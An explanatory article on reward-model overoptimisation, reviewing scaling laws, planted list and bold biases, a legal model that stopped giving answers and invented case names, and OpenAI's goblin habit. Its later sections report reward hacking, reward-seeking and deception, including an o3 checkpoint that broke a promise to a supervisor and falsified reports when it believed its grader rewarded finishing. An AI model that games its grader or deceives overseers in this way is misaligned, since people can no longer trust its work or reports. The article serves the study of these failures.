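The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, despite a KL divergence of 13. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

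For surface features, the dependence between error and quality is probably a more serious problem than heavy tails. A yes-or-no feature, such as the presence of a list, can add only a limited bonus, so it can't produce a heavy tail by itself. In the worked case, no distribution has a heavy tail, but quality still falls without limit as β shrinks because length affects both the error and the quality.

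Later work has extended the theory of tails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which optimisation stays useful if the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that the highest of N scores can grow like (log N)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for a normal tail and smaller for heavier ones. For N = 1,000, this is 2.6 if θ is 2 and 48 if θ is 0.5. They propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more severely. They prove that a fixed budget of Rényi divergence limits how far the score can inflate, even when the errors have heavy tails.

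### The curves since 2022

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised GPT-3-style policies against the proxies. The gold score typically rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

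They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The worked case above produces a curve of the same form, 0.33d − 0.63d².

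Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so their curves turned down later. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods.

The experiment measures disagreement between two reward models, so if the gold model also overvalues length, padding will look like improvement. Gao and colleagues say the design's main limitation is the gap between their labels and what people want.

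*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's comparisons replace the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't remove the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found that more training data helped, but they had no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the greatest possible gain in quality grows like

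√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit, so a larger KL budget is useless once the data have run out of information. Progress from data alone is slow, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any N up to 8,192. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns.

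Their theory also treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so it can't account for something learned about length from one answer carrying over to the next. The tests again used a model instead of people.

Quality doesn't always rise and then fall as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

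### Slowing the process without repairing the score

In the formula Σw/β, Σ and w set the direction in which the policy moves, and the penalty strength β sets how far. A stronger penalty therefore moves the policy less, but in the same direction. In the worked case, length moves 7.7 times as far as substance whatever β is.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so adding a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

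Stopping at the right point can still prevent most of the damage. In the worked case, a developer who knew the true quality would choose β = 1.35. But the developer can't tell from the score when the peak has passed, so finding it requires another measure of quality, such as new human ratings. A very tight KL budget also doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn substance first. In the 2024 study of DPO-like methods, policies with smaller KL budgets relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

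Changing the direction requires changing the score. One way to do this is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training data includes the answers it overrates. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by b · d · log k. Four rounds would add 1.39 · b · d. The gain comes entirely from reducing the term that makes the curve bend down, and the losses from selecting on noise remain.

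## Surface features amplified in training runs and released models

The shift formula Σw/β predicts that even a small weight can change a feature substantially if the policy's answers already vary in it. Researchers have tested this by deliberately introducing biases in small training runs, and OpenAI has traced one accidental case through several generations of ChatGPT.

### Planting a preference for lists

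In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how much biased data it takes to give a reward model a preference for a format. They began with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset rated by GPT-4, and deleted every pair that contained the format. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected response was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and had it compare 200 new pairs of the same kind.

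| Share of added pairs | Reward model prefers the bold version | Reward model prefers the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

A share of 0.14% is about 100 pairs, and 0.70% is about 500.

Such a small number of pairs is enough partly because nothing in the rest of the data contradicts them. After the deletions, only the added pairs have responses that differ in their use of lists, so only they change the weight on lists, and the response with the list is preferred in all of them. The two responses in each added pair also have no other difference that could explain the choice, so the whole update goes to the format. Ordinary preference data includes many pairs in which the response with the list was rejected, so 500 extra pairs would probably have less effect there.

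The reward model trained without any bold text still preferred it 57.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a remaining bias, which could come from the pretrained model. But with 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the result is only about two standard errors above an even split.

Zhang and colleagues then tuned a policy against the biased reward models. They had a Llama 3 model write five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, scored the responses, and used DPO to train the model on the best and worst response to each prompt. Choosing the highest and lowest scores strengthens the effect of a format bonus. Suppose that half of the responses have a list and that the bonus outweighs every other difference. The best response then has a list and the worst does not, unless all five have lists or none do, which happens one time in sixteen. About 94% of the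 training pairs would therefore favour lists. Without a bonus, 25% would favour lists, 25% would favour plain text, and the rest would be neutral.

The Llama model already used lists and bold text often, and training against the biased reward models made both more common. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can change its format much more easily than improve its content. They expect the effect to be largest in online training, where the reward model keeps scoring the policy's latest responses, because each round starts with more formatting than the last.

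Public leaderboards create a similar incentive. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. In about 170,000 of these comparisons, 42.8% of the preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 16.8% of the others. Some of that gap may exist because better models use more bold text. But when Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs that differed only in bold text, it chose the bold version 89.5% of the time. The gap was smaller in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. There, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the others. A developer who tunes a model to do well with an LLM judge may therefore add more formatting than readers want.

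### A legal model that stops answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did without a learned reward model and rewarded a language model for sounding like a lawyer:

score = 1.0 · citations + 0.7 · legal terms + 0.3 · length

The formula measures how many standard deviations each feature is from the untuned model's average, up to a limit of three. It does not measure whether the response contains an answer or whether that answer is correct.

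The policy was Qwen3-8B, an open model, and the training set had 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The instructions told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Sahoo and Shenk then tested it on 320 other questions:

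| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct responses | 50.0% | 7.2% |

The untuned model did no better than chance, so it had little legal skill to lose. After training, it largely stopped giving an answer line. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. But it gave only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set it got just one of five right.

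The cause was a limit of 256 tokens per response, which cut off the answer because it came last. Responses averaged 136 tokens early in training and 250 in the second half, and by the end they reached the limit. The score kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens.

The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and Sahoo and Shenk say that their experiment can't separate this from the effect of the token limit. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would separate the two. They also offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under such a score, but the proof assumes that a response can include an answer without changing its surface features. Under that assumption, adding an answer to a long response doesn't change its score, so the model gains nothing by leaving the answer out. With the token limit, however, the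 answer line takes up space that the model could use for more text that earns points.

Length did the most damage, although it had the smallest weight in the formula. The stated limits imply that one standard deviation of length was about 67 words, so the extra 86 words added roughly 0.3 × 86/67, or 0.4 points. The average score rose by about 2.2 points during training, so most of the gain must have come from citations and legal terms, which did not in themselves prevent the model from answering.

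The citations were also unreliable. In 84 test responses, Sahoo and Shenk found 12 case names, all of which passed an automatic format check. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case Bowers v. Hardwick. Some of the others may be shortened names of real cases, so only a search of a legal database could show how many the model invented.

The experiment used one model, one set of weights and one training run. Because its score was hand-written, the experiment is evidence about what optimisation does to surface features, but not about how reward models come to favour them.

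### Self-justification and repeated critiques

Learned reward models can also reward responses for including self-praise. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in creative writing, models tuned with RLHF often add a long explanation of how well their text meets the user's request, even when it doesn't.

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B-Base with two kinds of scorer. The first was an ordinary reward model. The second read two responses together, wrote principles for judging that piece of writing, criticised both responses and gave each a score from 0 to 10. Each round of training with the second scorer compared one of the policy's responses, picked at random, with each of the others. Those other responses earned +1 if they scored higher than the random one and −1 otherwise.

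The policy's mean response length was 1,872 with the ordinary reward model and 1,292 with the pairwise scorer, a difference of about 45%. Its self-explanation measure was 417 with the ordinary reward model, about seven times the 58 measured with the pairwise scorer. The difference in self-explanation is more telling, because a longer story may be a better story, but few readers want a story with an argument for its quality attached.

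A scorer that has to write out its reasons may be more likely to notice that such an argument is irrelevant. But the two training runs also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the critiques. The pairwise scorer's first training examples came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the higher score to the response it saw first about 60% of the time. To reduce this position bias, Jia and colleagues discarded examples in which the verdict changed with the order of the responses, and they adjusted the later training to reduce it further.

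Training a scorer to write critiques can also lead to reward hacking. The usual method rewards the scorer for choosing the right response, whatever reasons it gives. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that even in leading models, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. They therefore also rewarded the scorer for making the same points as human critiques.

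One way to measure this overlap is recall, the share of the human's points that the model's critique also makes. When recall was the reward, the model learned to write excessive or repeated critiques, because extra points could raise recall but never lower it. Suppose a person makes two objections to an essay. If one of a critique's two points matches an objection, its recall is 50%. A critique with ten points that include both objections has a recall of 100%, although the other eight are irrelevant.

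Wang and colleagues switched to the F1 score, which also depends on precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. In this example, the short critique has an F1 of 0.50 and the long one 0.33.

Earlier, they had tested several measures on 49 critiques they had labelled as sound or flawed. A version of recall was the most accurate, agreeing with 46 of the labels. The test did not reveal the problem because nobody had yet optimised a model to write critiques with high recall.

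### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case in a released product began with complaints that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, including the words "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a researcher who had noticed it mentioning them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't consider this alarming at the time.

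The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. With Nerdy selected, the model was instructed to act as a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. These figures imply that the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality.

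The instructions explained part of the difference, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI compared responses its models had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. The reward that developers had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

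This comparison shows only a correlation, so it has the weakness that Reber and colleagues describe. A response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Counterfactual pairs that differ only in the word "goblin" would show whether the word itself raised the score. The distinction hardly matters for the policy, though, because training also makes a word more common when it merely correlates with higher scores.

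OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in those responses, they also increased in responses without the instructions, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the word "goblin" went from appearing in 1 in 100 Nerdy responses to 3 in 100, it might go from 1 in 10,000 other responses to 3 in 10,000. This is roughly what would happen if training multiplied the odds of the word in every context. The model uses the same weights whatever its instructions, and nothing in the reward trained it to limit these words to the Nerdy personality.

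The habit then entered the training data for later models. Developers often reuse a model's responses in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Reusing responses this way creates a feedback loop. A reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so the model produces more responses that mention them. Developers then train the next model on some of these responses, and it starts out with the habit.

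Small effects can compound quickly in such a loop. If each of three generations multiplied a word's frequency by 2.75, as happened once with "goblin", the word would become about 21 times as common. A KL penalty would not prevent this, because a policy that starts out mentioning goblins often can keep doing so without being penalized. Comparing a tuned model only with its starting point would also miss the part of the habit that both share, so an audit needs to compare it with an earlier generation or human text too.

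The loop could continue without its original cause. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model still mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. When employees noticed that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction to suppress them. The instruction changed the model's behaviour in Codex but did not change its weights.

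Filtering training data may not be enough to remove a habit. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits, such as confusion about the date, that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up by imitating another model's responses. Removing examples that showed a trait often worked poorly. For some small sets of prompts, dropping those examples did not remove the date confusion, but having a different model write the responses did. The original model's text apparently carried the trait even in examples that did not visibly show it.

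OpenAI filtered for words, which are easier to detect than confusion about dates. But the data included a variety of creatures, which suggests that the model had learned a broader style of metaphor. Filtering out the known words could leave that style in place, and the model might then start using other words.

OpenAI gives only relative figures. A rise of 175% could take the word from one response in a million to 2.75 in a million, or from one in a hundred to 2.75 in a hundred, and only the second would annoy many readers. OpenAI also doesn't report how many datasets it examined, so nobody can tell how unlikely 76.2% would be for a reward unaffected by mentions of goblins. It doesn't report how large a score difference was associated with the creature words, what kind of scorer produced the Nerdy reward, or any results from a model trained entirely after the repair.

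Even so, it provides evidence that outsiders rarely have. Researchers who study the overuse of words like "nuanced" have to infer the cause by comparing released models. OpenAI could inspect the rewards, the responses written during training and the data it reused, and all three supported the same explanation.

### Drifting towards a reward or learning what earns it

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its models knew that mentioning goblins earned points, and reinforcement learning doesn't require such knowledge. But a capable model might also learn what its grader (the process that scores its output) rewards, and use that knowledge to decide what to write.

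*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is different from reward hacking, and *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. In a well-known experiment, a program playing a boat-racing game hacked its reward by driving in circles to collect points and never finishing the race, but it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model might decide not to cheat on a coding task because it expects the grader to notice. It then behaves as its developers want, but only because it expects a reward.

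The difference matters for correcting surface biases. A policy that has merely drifted towards lists will keep writing them until further training changes the habit, but one that writes lists because it predicts that its grader will reward them may stop as soon as it infers that the grader has changed. It could then write plainly in a test for excessive formatting and return to lists elsewhere.

When the grader rewards lists, both policies write them, so their output doesn't distinguish the two. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too. To change the belief, they trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader rewards. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might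 take that for a test.

Their first design used documents about one party at a time, and it failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader rewards may infer that users want the same thing, and follow the grader's preference for the users' sake.

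The final design makes two parties disagree. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers style f and that users prefer the opposite. A second copy reads the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

A model that follows users will use f less in the first case than in the second, so its gap will be negative. A model that follows the grader will have a positive gap. The researchers also ran versions in which the grader disagreed with OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law.

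They tested three choices of coding style. Two of these, single versus double quotation marks and two ways of building a list in Python, are strictly surface features because they don't change what the program does. The third, whether code handles errors or stops when one occurs, also affects how the program runs.

The main tests used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, though the growth was uncertain on some tasks. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader. If the model had generally become more obedient to authorities or better at remembering the documents, that would probably have affected those gaps too.

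A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
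|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the larger change came from telling it that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

Some of the late checkpoint's reasoning is explicit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number, and answers 4.

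To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known tendencies. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 gave 2 and 15 points. The check was less successful with a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training of that model, but the documents about graders may also have been more persuasive than the others, so the size of any single gap is uncertain. Changes between checkpoints are more reliable because all the checkpoints were given the same documents.

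The study shows that the late o3 checkpoint acted on what it believed about its grader, but the researchers had supplied that belief. The graders in the documents were automated scorers of code, and the study didn't test whether a policy tuned against an ordinary reward model discovers that the reward model favours lists or length. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to that question in an experiment at Anthropic, but they also supplied the knowledge. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they first taught a model about exploitable errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit them.

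*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the same method to try to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, and found that reinforcement learning did not make the model more reward-seeking. Anyone can repeat this test, because Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The two results don't contradict each other, since the models were trained differently and OpenAI's run may have used far more reinforcement learning. But the evidence that reward-seeking grows during an ordinary training run comes mainly from o3, which outsiders can't examine.
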